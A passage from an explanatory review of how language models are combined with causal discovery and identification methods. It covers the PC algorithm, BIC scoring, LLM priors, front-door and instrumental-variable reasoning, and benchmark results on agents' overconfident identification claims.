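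The two halves come from the same hospital, so a hidden common cause or a noisy sleep scale will produce the same failure in both. Data from another hospital are better, particularly if that hospital measures sleep differently. Before anyone opens the reserved data, the team can also ask the model what else would be true if its explanation were right. For example, if general health explains the link between exercise and memory, adjusting for a measure of health should shrink the partial correlation.

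A team can check how readily its model makes up explanations by adding a few pairs that passed to the list of failures. If the model justifies new arrows for those pairs just as confidently, its explanations for the real failures deserve little weight.

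## Combining a model's suggestions with causal discovery algorithms

A failed independence test shows that a draft graph is wrong, but seldom identifies the error. Causal discovery algorithms instead start from the data and infer a graph, or a set of graphs that fit equally well, without using the meaning of the variables. A language model usually has only those meanings, so it makes sense to combine the two. How well this works depends largely on whether the algorithm can reject the model's suggestions when the data contradict them.

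### How the PC algorithm works

The best-known algorithm, PC, takes its name from its inventors, the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It builds a graph out of independence tests. Suppose the truth about a group of older adults is this:

```
street noise -> sleep quality
age -> sleep quality
sleep quality -> memory
age -> memory
```

PC gets only the four columns of data. If every test gives the right answer, it proceeds like this:

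1. Join every pair of variables with a plain line, six in all.
2. Test each pair with nothing held fixed. Noise and age are unrelated, so their line goes.
3. Test the remaining pairs with one variable held fixed. Noise and memory stay related, even with sleep held fixed, because sleep is a collider between noise and age. Holding it fixed opens a path from noise through age to memory.
4. Test with two variables held fixed. Noise and memory are unrelated once both sleep and age are fixed, so their line goes too. Four lines remain.
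5. Look for colliders. Noise and age each have a line to sleep but none to each other, and PC separated them without holding sleep fixed. Both arrows must therefore point into sleep.
6. Work out the other directions. An arrow from memory to sleep would make sleep a collider between noise and memory, but PC had to hold sleep fixed to separate them, so the arrow runs from sleep to memory. The arrow from age must also point to memory, because the reverse would close a loop.

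PC recovers all four arrows here. With unlimited data, it always finds the right set of equivalent graphs if the true graph has no loops, the data include every common cause of two variables, and no two effects exactly cancel. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for hidden common causes but leaves more arrows undecided.

Tests on real samples can also give wrong results. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* gives an example with the same structure, in which education and race affect occupation, which affects income. A variant of PC that runs extra tests before declaring a collider correctly found that education and race were unrelated, but wrongly found that they were still unrelated with occupation held fixed. It gave both results equal weight and left some lines without a direction.

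Even perfect independence tests can also leave the direction of some edges unknown. In the hospital example with the inherited heart condition, PC draws arrows into death from the condition, the drug and severity, but leaves the edge between severity and the drug undirected. Depending on that edge's direction, the drug appears either to save five patients in a hundred or to kill 19. More data won't settle the direction, but a language model that has learned how doctors prescribe probably can.

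### Searching for the best score

Score-based algorithms rate whole graphs instead of testing pairs. A common rating is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

$$\text{BIC}(G) = \ln P(D \mid G) - \frac{k}{2}\ln N$$

The first term measures how well graph G fits the data D. The second is a penalty that grows with k, the number of probabilities the graph needs, and N, the number of patients. With 1,000 patients, the penalty is about 3.5 points per probability. If severity and the drug cause death, the graph needs four death rates, one for each combination. Adding the heart condition as a cause doubles that to eight and raises the penalty by about 14 points, so the new arrow improves the score only if it improves the fit by more than 14 points.

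Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs, too many to score. Most programs therefore start from one graph, make the single addition, deletion or reversal that raises the score most, and repeat until no single change helps, so they can easily miss the best graph. This approach also assumes that the data include all common causes, and it gives equivalent graphs the same score, so it can't determine the direction of the line between severity and the drug either.

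### Five places for a suggestion

A language model's suggestions can enter these algorithms in several ways:

- *As fixed arrows.* The algorithm must keep them, whatever the tests show.
- *As soft priors.* A graph earns extra points for containing a suggested arrow, and strong enough data can outweigh the bonus.
- *As weights among algorithms.* Several algorithms analyse the data, and the model rates how far to trust each one where they disagree.
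- *As a starting point.* The model drafts a graph or proposes changes, and the score decides which changes stay.
- *As a stand-in for the independence test.* A program asks the model, instead of the data, whether noise and memory are unrelated once sleep and age are fixed.

Cohrs and colleagues tried the last of these in 2024, taking a majority vote over the model's repeated answers. The approach is now mostly of historical interest. It uses no data, so the result is another draft by the model, assembled from its answers to many small questions.

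The damage a soft prior can do depends on the model's confidence. Suppose the bonus is the logarithm of the odds the model gives an arrow, and the arrow is false and adds one parameter. By chance, the arrow will raise the log-likelihood by about 0.5 on average. At 80% confidence the bonus is 1.4, and the BIC penalty exceeds the combined gain in any sample of more than about 44 patients. At 99% the bonus is 4.6, and the false arrow typically stays in the graph until the sample reaches about 27,000. Kumar and colleagues found that models often attach high confidence to reversed and indirect arrows, which is a problem for this design.

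### Fixed arrows in PC

Srivastava and colleagues tested the fixed-arrow approach on their four recent graphs. GPT-4 drafts a graph by breadth-first search. PC then runs as usual, except that it can't remove a line between two variables that GPT-4 connected, even when a test finds them unrelated. The drafted arrows get their directions first, and PC's rules then direct the remaining lines.

The table gives F1 on simulated data with curved relationships.

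| Graph | Variables | PC alone | GPT-4 alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, breathing | 11 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The combination has the highest score in every row, although its 0.07 on the largest graph is too low to be useful. On the breathing graph it found 16 of the 20 true arrows. GPT-4 alone found nine and PC alone found one, so at least six of the 16 were in neither graph. PC had probably found those lines but pointed them the wrong way or left them undirected, and the fixed arrows then allowed its rules to direct them correctly.

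These figures come from runs with a test designed for straight-line relationships. With a test that can detect curves, the combined score rose to 0.73 on the Alzheimer's graph but fell to 0.50 on the bus graph, below the 0.57 of PC with the simpler test. Srivastava and colleagues point out that at least one version always came first, but a researcher without a reference graph would have no way to know which.

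The sleep example shows the rule's weakness. Suppose the model adds an arrow from street noise straight to memory, on the grounds that noise distracts people. Step 4 would normally remove that line, but the rule makes PC keep it, even with data from a million patients.

The false arrow also affects the line between sleep and memory. PC inferred that sleep affects memory, and not the reverse, partly because no line connected noise and memory. With the false arrow in place, that inference fails, and the line between sleep and memory stays undirected unless the model also suggested its direction.

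Srivastava and colleagues also tried deleting some arrows afterwards based on their test results. Removing a quarter of them lowered F1 on the Alzheimer's graph from 0.66 to 0.53. However, the procedure as described sorts the arrows from the lowest p-value up and removes those at the top of the list, which, taken literally, deletes the arrows with the strongest support. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether removing the arrows with the weakest support would help.

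On the Alzheimer's graph, forbidding arrows between a random quarter of the pairs that GPT-4 had left unconnected lowered F1 from 0.62 to 0.58, and doing so for three quarters of them lowered it to 0.54. When a model's draft leaves a pair unconnected, it is better to use the data to determine whether an arrow belongs there.

### Averaging the model with the data

*LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* averages two sets of probabilities. One comes from running three causal discovery algorithms on repeated samples, and the other comes from the three small models, given disguised variable names. For every pair of variables, each set contains the probabilities of an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, an undirected line, and no connection.

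Invented figures for severity and the drug show how this works.

| | Severity → drug | Drug → severity | Undirected | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Models | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The algorithms supply most of the evidence that a link exists, and the models supply its direction. On the 26 published graphs, the mean F1 was 0.66 for the algorithms, 0.57 for the models and 0.76 for averaging the two, which scored higher than either source alone on 22 of the graphs. The algorithms found 80% of the true arrows but directed only 77% of those correctly, while the models found 60% and directed 96% of those correctly. Averaging corrected the direction of 210 of the 312 true arrows that the algorithms had reversed or left unclear.

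A false arrow can still end up in the graph if the models give it a high probability, because the program keeps any pair whose average probability of a link is at least 0.3. For example, if the models give a false arrow a probability of 0.7 and the algorithms find it in none of the samples, the average is 0.35, so the program keeps the arrow.

The data were also unusually favourable. The team simulated 10,000 clean rows from each reference graph, with every variable recorded, and says this setting probably inflates the algorithms' scores. With 1,000 rows, F1 fell to 0.67.

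### Letting the score judge each change

CauScientist, a system by Peng and colleagues, starts from either an algorithm's graph or the language model's, whichever has the better BIC. The language model then proposes one change at a time, and the program accepts a change only if it improves the score. On the Alarm graph, the combination had a structural Hamming distance of 17.8, compared with 19.4 for AVICI, a neural network trained to infer graphs from data, and 61.8 for Qwen3-32B's own draft.

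That is a large improvement on the model but a small one on the algorithm. When it started from FCI's graph instead, the system with Qwen3-32B ended slightly further from the truth than FCI alone (31.2 against 30.0). On the five-variable Cancer graph, Qwen3-32B drew every arrow correctly by itself, but the system that started from FCI's graph had an F1 of 0.87. Some wrong arrows apparently scored better than the right ones.

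Peng and colleagues' data included experiments on every variable, which hospital records don't. With records alone, reversing the arrow between severity and the drug leaves the BIC unchanged, so a rule that accepts only improvements would reject the reversal even if the language model was right to suggest it. Without experimental data, this design therefore makes little use of the models' ability to choose directions, which is what they do best.

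### Directions only, on unpublished graphs

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* lets the model influence only the directions of arrows from the start. Gemini 2.5 Flash lists arrows that must or cannot exist, and the method keeps only those that appear in all five runs. A required arrow can direct a line that survived the tests on the data, but can't add one. A program based on formal argumentation, a branch of logic for handling conflicting claims, then looks for a graph consistent with all the test results. If none exists, it drops the least credible result and tries again. In the education example, this removes the one wrong test result and recovers the true graph.

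The team tested this on 54 of its random CauseNet graphs. The table shows mean F1.

| Variables | Model alone | PC variant | PC variant with the model's directions | Argumentation | Argumentation with the model's directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The model's directions helped at every size, but the gain within the argumentation method shrank from 0.14 to 0.02 as the number of variables grew. At 15 variables, simply imposing the same directions in the PC variant worked slightly better than the argumentation method.

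Adding the model's suggested directions lowered F1 by 0.12 on average where those directions were poor and the tests on the data were good. The program treats each added direction as certain and discards test results that contradict it. The loss was at most 0.01 when the model saw only variable names, so detailed descriptions can mislead as well as help. Another model wrote those descriptions with access to the true graph, so the gains in the table are optimistic.

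### Showing the model its best attempts

CLARA, the system in *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals*, uses data to guide the model's proposals. GPT-5.2 drafts seven graphs, and a program scores each against the records of 3,856 first-time mothers. The next prompt includes the seven best graphs so far. After five rounds, the program merges the best ones.

The team gave each method 13 variables and compared the resulting graphs with an obstetrician's graph, which had 31 arrows. They scored the graphs by structural intervention distance, the number of wrongly estimated effects.

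| Method | Intervention distance |
|---|---|
| PC | 83 |
| GPT-5.2, one draft | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.2, one draft improved by climbing the score | 21.0 |
| CLARA | 0.0 |

The third row shows the risk of using small datasets to revise a good draft graph. Only 5.9% of the women had preeclampsia, and an algorithm whose score penalizes every arrow can easily delete a real but weak cause of a rare outcome.

The perfect 0.0 is less impressive than it looks because CLARA's graph has 61 arrows among 78 pairs, including all 31 of the obstetrician's. Extra arrows can't raise this distance when no true arrow is missing. An obstetrician then rated 26 of the 30 extra arrows as established and the other four as plausible. If the ratings are right, the reference graph left out nearly half of the known arrows, so agreement with it is a weak test.

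The result also depends on the model. With the older Llama 3.3, CLARA's distance was 31.4, still better than the 47.4 for a single draft by the same model.

### Weighing algorithms against each other

*Causal Ensemble Agent* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model rate algorithms instead of arrows. Six algorithms each analyse many resamples of the data, and each algorithm's support for an arrow is the share of resamples in which it finds that arrow. If an arrow's average support is close to the cutoff, GPT-5.5 reads a summary of the data and each algorithm's assumptions, then rates each algorithm from 0 to 10.

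Suppose the six algorithms give an arrow support of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The plain average is 0.48, just below a cutoff of 0.5. If the model rates the algorithms 8, 7, 7, 3, 2 and 2, the weighted average is 0.65 and the arrow stays. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest support, so the model's ratings can't add an arrow that every algorithm missed.

Across eight datasets, the model's weights lowered the error ratio (0 means a perfect graph) by 42% on average compared with equal weights. The benefit varied, with the ratio falling from 0.28 to 0.09 on the Asia dataset but only from 0.47 to 0.43 on real data about Arctic sea ice. On real data about Alzheimer's disease, the system tied with BOSS, one of its own six algorithms, and on data about Sangiovese grapes, BOSS alone did better than the system.

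Li and colleagues argue that having a model rate algorithms reduces the risk that it recites a famous graph. Some risk remains because the prompt names the variables and shows which algorithms support the disputed arrow, so a model that remembers the arrow can rate those algorithms higher. GPT-5.5 drew the Asia graph perfectly when asked for it directly, and Asia and Alarm were among the datasets where the weights it gave the algorithms helped most.

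### The case for keeping models out of the decision

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, object to nearly all of these designs. They argue that a model's output should never influence whether an arrow exists or which way it points, even as a soft prior.

Their first reason is that a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal graph predicts each variable from its direct causes alone. If a text says that rain wet the ground and people therefore walked carefully, the model uses the rain to predict the careful walking, although the rain adds nothing once we know the ground is wet. In their experiments, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 often recognised causal links less reliably when unrelated text separated the cause from the effect, or when the effect was mentioned first.

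This shows that models from 2024 misread some sentences, but a model could still have learned that doctors prescribe according to severity, regardless of word order.

Their argument about guarantees is stronger. PC and the best score-based methods come with proofs that they reach the right set of equivalent graphs as the data grow. A false fixed arrow voids the proof, as the arrow from noise to memory does. For soft priors, Wu and colleagues raise several problems:

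- *The scales don't match.* The fit to the data grows with the number of patients and the bonus does not, so one of them may swamp the other.
- *Some priors don't break down by variable.* Fast searches rescore only the variable whose causes have changed. A claim such as "A causes B, perhaps indirectly" depends on the whole graph.
- *A wrong prior can reward the wrong change.* An edit that brings the graph closer to the truth may lower the total score.
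- *An adjusted test is no longer the same test.* Some researchers shift the test statistic to reflect prior knowledge. Lowering the usual cutoff from 3.84 to 1.84, for example, raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 17%.

The first objection goes too far. Bayes' theorem, written in logarithms, adds the log of the prior to the log-probability of the data, which BIC approximates. The prior's influence should shrink as the number of patients grows. The bigger problem is that a model's stated confidence is not a well-calibrated probability, which is enough to keep a false arrow in the graph even in a study of 20,000 people.

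Wu and colleagues also argue that researchers testing a method on a graph they already know can write prompts that contain the answer, for example by including background text that says gene X causes disease Y. They gave GPT-4 either carefully edited background or general text from sources such as Wikipedia for 14 well-known networks. The edited text led to fewer wrong suggestions, but the soft priors rejected few of the wrong ones with either text, so the improvement came from the prompt rather than the method.

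The 2026 systems address some of these concerns. Averaging and weighting let the data override the model's suggestions when its confidence is low, but not always when it is high. Disguising the variable names makes a famous graph harder to recognise, though the disguises were imperfect. The random CauseNet graphs are the best test, since no model can reproduce them from memory. The model's suggested edge directions still helped there, by a modest amount on larger graphs.

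Losing the guarantee also matters less than it might seem, because the guarantee assumes unlimited data. In Srivastava and colleagues' simulations, PC scored only 0.07 on the breathing graph even though no common cause was hidden. A researcher with data on a few thousand patients loses little by letting a model choose some directions, but with a few hundred thousand patients, fixing the model's arrows could do more harm than good.

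Wu and colleagues propose letting the language model guide the search while the score makes every decision. In their tests on ten well-known networks, GPT-4 suggested better changes than a standard random search. But their system also has the model remove unlikely pairs of variables before the search begins. The search never considers those pairs, so the data can't restore them. The model is therefore deciding that some arrows don't exist, which breaks their own rule.

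### When a hybrid is worth using

A hybrid makes most sense for a dataset with perhaps 10 to 40 well-described variables, several thousand rows and no obvious unmeasured common causes. It would help little with a graph like the 63-variable one, where both sources failed. It is also unnecessary when experts agree on the arrows and the team only needs to test them. Newer models should make better suggestions, but the data will still lack any variables that weren't measured.

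Hidden common causes are the most serious danger. Suppose general health, which nobody recorded, affects both exercise and memory, and exercise has no effect on memory. PC finds that exercise and memory are related and draws a line between them. If a model is then asked for the direction, it will very likely answer that exercise improves memory. The resulting arrow is false but seems to be supported by both data and knowledge. The format in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* cannot mark a link as due to a hidden cause, and most other systems assume that there are no hidden causes. The answers a model can choose from should therefore include "an unrecorded third variable".

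For a team that does want a hybrid, a cautious order of work is:

1. Forbid every arrow that runs backwards in time. Dates are much better evidence than a model's opinion, and they may settle the line between severity and the drug on their own.
2. Run several algorithms on many resamples of the data, without the model, and list the lines whose direction is unclear or whose existence the algorithms dispute.
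3. Ask the model about those lines only, an approach that *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* suggests for future work. Have an expert check the answers.
4. Label every arrow that rests on the model's answer.
5. Find the adjustment set for the effect under study with each labelled arrow as drawn, reversed and removed.

Reversing most of the labelled arrows probably won't change the adjustment set, so the team can leave them as they are. If reversing one turns a confounder into a mediator, as it does for severity, that arrow needs better evidence than a model's answer before anyone relies on the estimate.

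## Deciding whether the effect can be identified from the graph

Once a team has settled on a graph, algebra is enough to determine whether the effect can be identified from the team's data. Free programs do this algebra exactly. Language models can do it too, but less reliably, and their most common mistake is to classify an effect as identifiable when it isn't.

### From paths to a formula

In the drug example with frailty, which the hospital doesn't record, three paths connect the drug with death:

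- drug → death
- drug ← severity → death
- drug ← severity ← frailty → death

The first path is the effect under study. The other two are back-door paths, and severity is a non-collider on both, so holding it fixed blocks them. Severity is therefore an adjustment set even though frailty is unmeasured, and the adjustment formula applies as before.

Listing paths soon becomes impractical. If arrows join every pair of 12 variables, almost ten million paths connect the treatment with the outcome. Programs can test a proposed adjustment set without listing any:

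1. Delete the arrows that leave the treatment, so that only back-door paths remain.
2. Keep the treatment, the outcome, the proposed set and everything that affects any of them. Drop the rest.
3. Draw a line between any two variables that point to the same variable, then ignore the direction of every arrow.
4. Delete the proposed set. If no route still joins the treatment to the outcome, the set closes every back-door path.

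In the example, deleting severity leaves the drug with no lines at all, so severity passes.

The program must also check that the set excludes the treatment and everything the treatment affects. In the earlier variant, where Z is the patient's condition a week after treatment, step 1 disconnects the drug from every other variable. Z therefore passes the path test even though it is a mediator.

### When no adjustment set works

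Suppose, as before, that unrecorded general health affects both exercise and memory. The back-door path through health has no measured variable on it, so no adjustment set exists. The *front-door criterion* may still give an answer if sleep is the only route from exercise to memory. It has three conditions:

- Every path along the arrows from the treatment to the outcome passes through the mediator.
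- No back-door path from the treatment to the mediator is open.
- Holding the treatment fixed closes every back-door path from the mediator to the outcome.

The analyst then estimates two effects that health doesn't confound and multiplies them. In the earlier data on 400 people, exercise had a correlation of 0.5 with sleep and 0.45 with memory, and sleep had a correlation of 0.5 with memory. The effect of exercise on sleep is 0.5. The effect of sleep on memory, with exercise held fixed, is (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.45) / (1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.37. Their product is 0.18, compared with the crude figure of 0.45, and matches the effect given earlier for the case of a hidden common cause.

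The general formula doesn't need straight-line relationships:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid x', m)\,P(x')$$

The inner sum is the adjustment formula for the mediator's effect on the outcome, with the treatment as the adjustment set. The outer sum weights the result by how often treatment x leads to each value of the mediator.

These conditions are hard to meet. The estimate of 0.18 is wrong if exercise also improves memory through blood flow to the brain, or if stress disturbs both sleep and memory.

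Back-door and front-door adjustment are special cases of a general procedure, the *ID algorithm*, which Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl showed to be complete. It takes any causal graph with its unmeasured common causes marked, and either returns a formula for the effect or shows that none exists without further assumptions. The algorithm splits the graph into groups of variables linked by hidden common causes and works out a separate factor for each group.

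In 2002, Jin Tian and Pearl proved a simpler rule that covers many cases and can be checked by hand. Once every variable that doesn't affect the outcome is dropped, the effect is identifiable if no chain of hidden common causes connects the treatment to anything it affects directly. The front-door graph meets this condition because the hidden cause connects exercise to memory, but exercise directly affects only sleep. If an arrow from exercise to memory is added, the rule no longer applies, and the ID algorithm shows that no formula exists.

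| Program | Where it runs | What it works out |
|---|---|---|
| DAGitty | Web browser, R | Adjustment sets, implied independences, possible instruments |
| DoWhy | Python | Adjustment sets, front-door and instrument formulas, the ID algorithm; it also estimates the effect |
| y0 | Python | The ID algorithm, and versions of it for counterfactual questions such as the effect among patients who actually got the drug |

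### Why a program should do this step

Models that reason at length in prose tend to lose track of the graph. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) uses a test in which a model is told which lettered variables are correlated or independent and must decide whether a causal claim holds in every graph that fits those facts. On one question about five variables, the open model Qwen3.5-27B wrote 47,000 characters, misapplied d-separation, lost one of the connections and gave the wrong answer. The same model answered correctly when it first had to fill in a fixed form listing the variables, connections and colliders.

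Over all 1,162 questions, the form raised F1 from 77.5 to 86.5 without any outside software. The gain did not come from extra writing, because when the model wrote out the same analysis as free text before answering, its F1 fell to 67.6, compared with 73.0 for answering directly in the same run. Most of the remaining errors with the form came from building the graph, and few came from reading it. A team that already has an expert-checked graph saved in a file can skip the building step and use a program to read the graph without error.

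Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer doesn't solve the problem, because a question about adjustment sets can have many right answers. Suppose a model names a valid set 60% of the time, split evenly among four sets, and names the same invalid set the other 40%. Each valid set makes up about 15% of the answers, so the invalid set is likely to be chosen, and asking more times makes that more likely.

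*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, August 2026) tests a method in which a model answers each question eight times, and a program checks every answer against the graph and picks the one that passes the most checks. Some questions asked for an adjustment set, and others for a set that separates two variables. On 1,111 groups of answers, the program picked a correct answer 42.1% of the time, compared with about 31% for majority voting. A larger language model acting as judge did about as well as majority voting. On a subset of questions with several right answers, 32 attempts raised the program's accuracy to 57.9%, while voting stopped improving at 32.5%.

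These accuracies are low because the program can choose only among the answers the model offers, and the models were small and fairly old, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In a separate test on estimating effects, the checker gave full marks to 585 answers, 51 of which were wrong. Six of the wrong answers included the treatment itself in the adjustment set, which the path test alone didn't catch. The other 45 were so close to the cutoff in the question that the checker accepted them within its tolerance.

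A program that can check an adjustment set can also compute one, so the model's eight attempts are unnecessary if the graph is reliable. Vaidya and colleagues tested this on graphs described in text, counting only the cases where the software could run on the extracted graph. When the text stated the arrows or mechanisms clearly, extracting one graph and solving it exactly was right 93–97% of the time, compared with 82–84% for checking each answer. When the text was a story with distracting details, the two methods were about equal, at 84% and 86%. Checking separate answers is therefore mainly useful when different readings of a text produce different graphs.

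### Instruments and whose effect they measure

An *instrument* is a variable that shifts the treatment and has no other connection with the outcome. Han (2024), in *Mining Causality*, sets out the three usual conditions:

- *Relevance.* The instrument is associated with the treatment.
- *Exclusion.* It affects the outcome only through the treatment.
- *Independence.* It is unrelated to the unmeasured causes of the outcome.

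The doctor on duty could be an instrument for the drug. Suppose the hospital didn't record severity, but patients still see doctors by chance, and the doctors still prescribe the drug at rates of either 70% or 30%. In these invented figures, 26% of the frequent prescribers' patients die, compared with 30% of the others'. The usual estimate divides the difference in deaths by the difference in prescribing:

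$$\frac{0.26 - 0.30}{0.70 - 0.30} = -0.10$$

This appears to show that the drug saves ten patients in a hundred, but the result applies only to some patients. The table groups patients by what each kind of doctor would do.

| Patients | Share | Death rate without the drug | Death rate with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the drug from either kind of doctor | 30% | never seen | 0.50 |
| Get it only from a frequent prescriber | 40% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
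| Get it from neither | 30% | 0.10 | never seen |

Only the middle group's treatment depends on the doctor, and the effect in that group is −0.10. If the drug has no effect on the other two groups, its average effect in all patients is 0.4 × (−0.10) = −0.04. If it would instead kill 20 in 100 of the patients who never get it, and still has no effect on the third group, the average is +0.02, so the drug does harm overall. Both possibilities produce the same records. The two missing death rates could each be anything from 0 to 1, so the average effect could be anywhere from −0.22 to +0.38.

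Even the claim about the middle group needs a fourth assumption, *monotonicity*, which means that no patient would get the drug from an infrequent prescriber but not from a frequent one. If 10% of patients violate this assumption and the drug saves 30 in 100 of them, while it saves 10 in 100 of the 50% who get it only from frequent prescribers, the formula gives (−0.05 + 0.03) / 0.4 = −0.05, which is weaker than the effect in either group.

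Reading −0.10 as the average effect in the whole population requires assuming something like the same effect for every patient. That is hard to believe when doctors choose whom to treat partly by who will benefit. If the graph contains an instrument, DoWhy lists the instrument's formula beside the others, so users should check which assumption would make that formula equal the effect they want.

Exclusion is usually the most doubtful condition. If frequent prescribers also monitor their patients more closely, and this prevents two deaths per hundred patients, the drug accounts for only half of the difference in deaths and the estimate should be −0.05. Dividing by the difference in prescribing magnifies such errors. If the two kinds of doctor differed by only ten percentage points, the same monitoring would shift the estimate by 0.20.

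### Asking a model for instruments

Data can confirm relevance, but researchers mostly have to defend exclusion by argument, which is why Han thinks language models could help. He asks GPT-4 to play the person who makes the treatment decision, such as a student deciding whether to go to college:

1. The model lists 40 factors that could sway the decision but would affect the outcome (here, later earnings) only through it.
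2. From those, it picks the factors least likely to be associated with confounders that the researcher names, such as ability and school quality.

Neither prompt mentions instruments because, according to Han, a model asked for them directly tends to repeat the ones in published papers, such as distance to the nearest college. He tried the method on six examples covering schooling, supply and demand, and peer influence, and the lists contained both familiar instruments and apparently new ones. In a survey, empirical economists rated some of the new candidates at least as valid as the established ones.

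Those ratings measure how convincing a candidate looks, and a convincing instrument can turn out to be invalid. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026), which has several model-based agents propose, criticise and refine candidates, gives the example of rainfall as an instrument for the effect of war on a country's progress. Later research cast doubt on this instrument because rain can affect a country's progress in ways other than through war.

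Someone who uses a model's candidate instrument still has to argue that it affects the outcome only through the treatment, find data that record it, and say whose decisions it changes. Han suggests that a long list of candidates could help because several instruments for one treatment allow a statistical test. If two of them give different estimates, at least one may be invalid, or both may be valid but change different people's decisions. If a researcher tries 40 candidates and reports only the one with the most striking result, the confidence interval means little.

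### Twelve agents, a story and a data table

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is the largest test of this step. A program draws a random causal graph, a language model turns it into a story with realistic variable names, and hidden equations generate the data. An agent receives the story and the data, can run code, and answers questions about the graph, predictions, effects and counterfactuals. Many data tables replace important variables with several noisy measurements each and give the true values for only a few rows. If the requested effect can't be identified from the graph, the correct answer is to abstain.

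Twelve agents each took two exams three times. The realistic exam had 100 questions, modelled on the mix of problems in published studies, and the hard exam had 200. All the agents could read the graph from the story, and on the 17 questions that asked for the graph, they recovered every arrow or connection in 606 of 612 attempts. Three of the six misses were safety refusals. Models did far worse when they rebuilt diagrams from real papers.

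The difference shows how much the stories revealed about the graph. The language model that wrote each story also checked it against the graph and revised it until no arrow was missing or reversed. The stories also included which variables were unobserved. The exams therefore measure reading, algebra and estimation, and provide no evidence about whether a model knows what causes what. A researcher with a real dataset has no such story describing the graph.

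The agents differed mainly in judging whether an effect was identifiable. The first two numeric columns show the percentage of correct answers among questions marked simply right or wrong. The last two cover only questions on which the agent abstained or should have abstained.

| Agent | Realistic exam | Hard exam | Abstention, realistic | Abstention, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 90.4 | 95.8 | 99.4 |
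| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6 | 85.4 | 52.1 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5 | 83.9 | 48.0 | 83.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 45.8 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 72.5 | 72.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2 | 47.4 | 29.1 | 35.2 |

Fable's score of 68.6% is misleadingly low because its provider's safety filter blocked some stories, and these counted as failures. Before the hard exam, the team removed the stories that triggered the filter.

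On the realistic exam, eight agents correctly answered at least 96% of the right-or-wrong questions that didn't call for abstention, but all of them except Astra were right about abstaining only 34–60% of the time. Only 16 questions on that exam called for abstention, so small differences between agents mean little. The hard exam had 56 such questions, and Astra abstained on all of them in every run. Its lead comes from abstaining correctly, since it scored 78% on the hard exam's other right-or-wrong questions, behind several open-weight models.

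Many agents were also inconsistent across runs. Kimi K3 passed 82% of the realistic exam's right-or-wrong questions at least once in three runs, but only 53% in all three.

### Claiming too much from an instrument

Of the wrong answers that came from faulty reasoning, 59% were false claims that an effect was identifiable. Nearly two thirds of those claims (502 of 796) were about graphs with an instrument.

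In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate. Soil permeability, which nobody recorded, affects both irrigation and erosion. The question asks which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion. An agent can also reply that no adjustment set exists but the effect is identifiable some other way, or that the effect isn't identifiable. The last reply is correct, because the subsidy can be used to estimate the effect only on farms where it changes the decision to irrigate. Seven agents chose the instrument, the subsidy, in all three runs. Only GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time.

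The agents' notes show that they reached the same error in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed a straight-line relationship that is not in the story. Kimi K2.6 worked out that an instrument gives only a local effect, then rejected that conclusion because "the problem might not be that nuanced". Gemini began with the wrong answer but corrected itself after noticing that the subsidy works only where the soil is permeable, which makes a constant effect implausible.

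Some agents made the opposite mistake, which accounted for 19% of the faulty reasoning. They saw an unrecorded common cause and gave up on identifying the effect, even though the front-door criterion applied. Among the hard exam's 30 front-door questions, the average score on those marked right or wrong was 41%, but Astra scored 87%.

An agent could avoid most errors of both kinds by giving the graph to suitable software. The benchmark's answers came from DoWhy and y0, but the packages listed for the agents included neither, and the agents had no internet access, so the exams don't show how well they would do with the usual tools. Since the agents read the graphs almost perfectly, running the ID algorithm would probably have corrected most of their false claims.

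The marking also enforces a single standard of proof, as Leban and colleagues acknowledge. An agent would fail a question like the one about the drug if it answered "between −0.22 and +0.38", or if it openly assumed a constant effect and answered −0.10. The abstention score therefore partly measures whether an agent adopts the benchmark's rules, though an agent that claims the effect is identified without stating its extra assumption is wrong under any rules.

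### Intervals that are too narrow

Even when the agents judged identification correctly, they were overconfident in their estimates. Only 39% of their 2,231 95% intervals contained the true effect. The share was 79% when the data recorded every variable cleanly and 29% with the worst measurements. GPT-6 Astra's intervals contained the true effect 46% of the time, which is why it came fourth overall on the hard exam despite its high pass rate.

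Leban and colleagues classify 72% of the misses as good estimates with intervals that were too narrow, typically by a factor of 2.7. That classification is lenient. In one front-door question, the true effect was −0.121, but Claude Fable 5.1 estimated −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013, and called the effect "essentially null". The benchmark divides the error by one plus the size of the effect, which gives 0.09 here. This is within its tolerance of 0.25, so the estimate counts as accurate even though it missed six sevenths of the effect.

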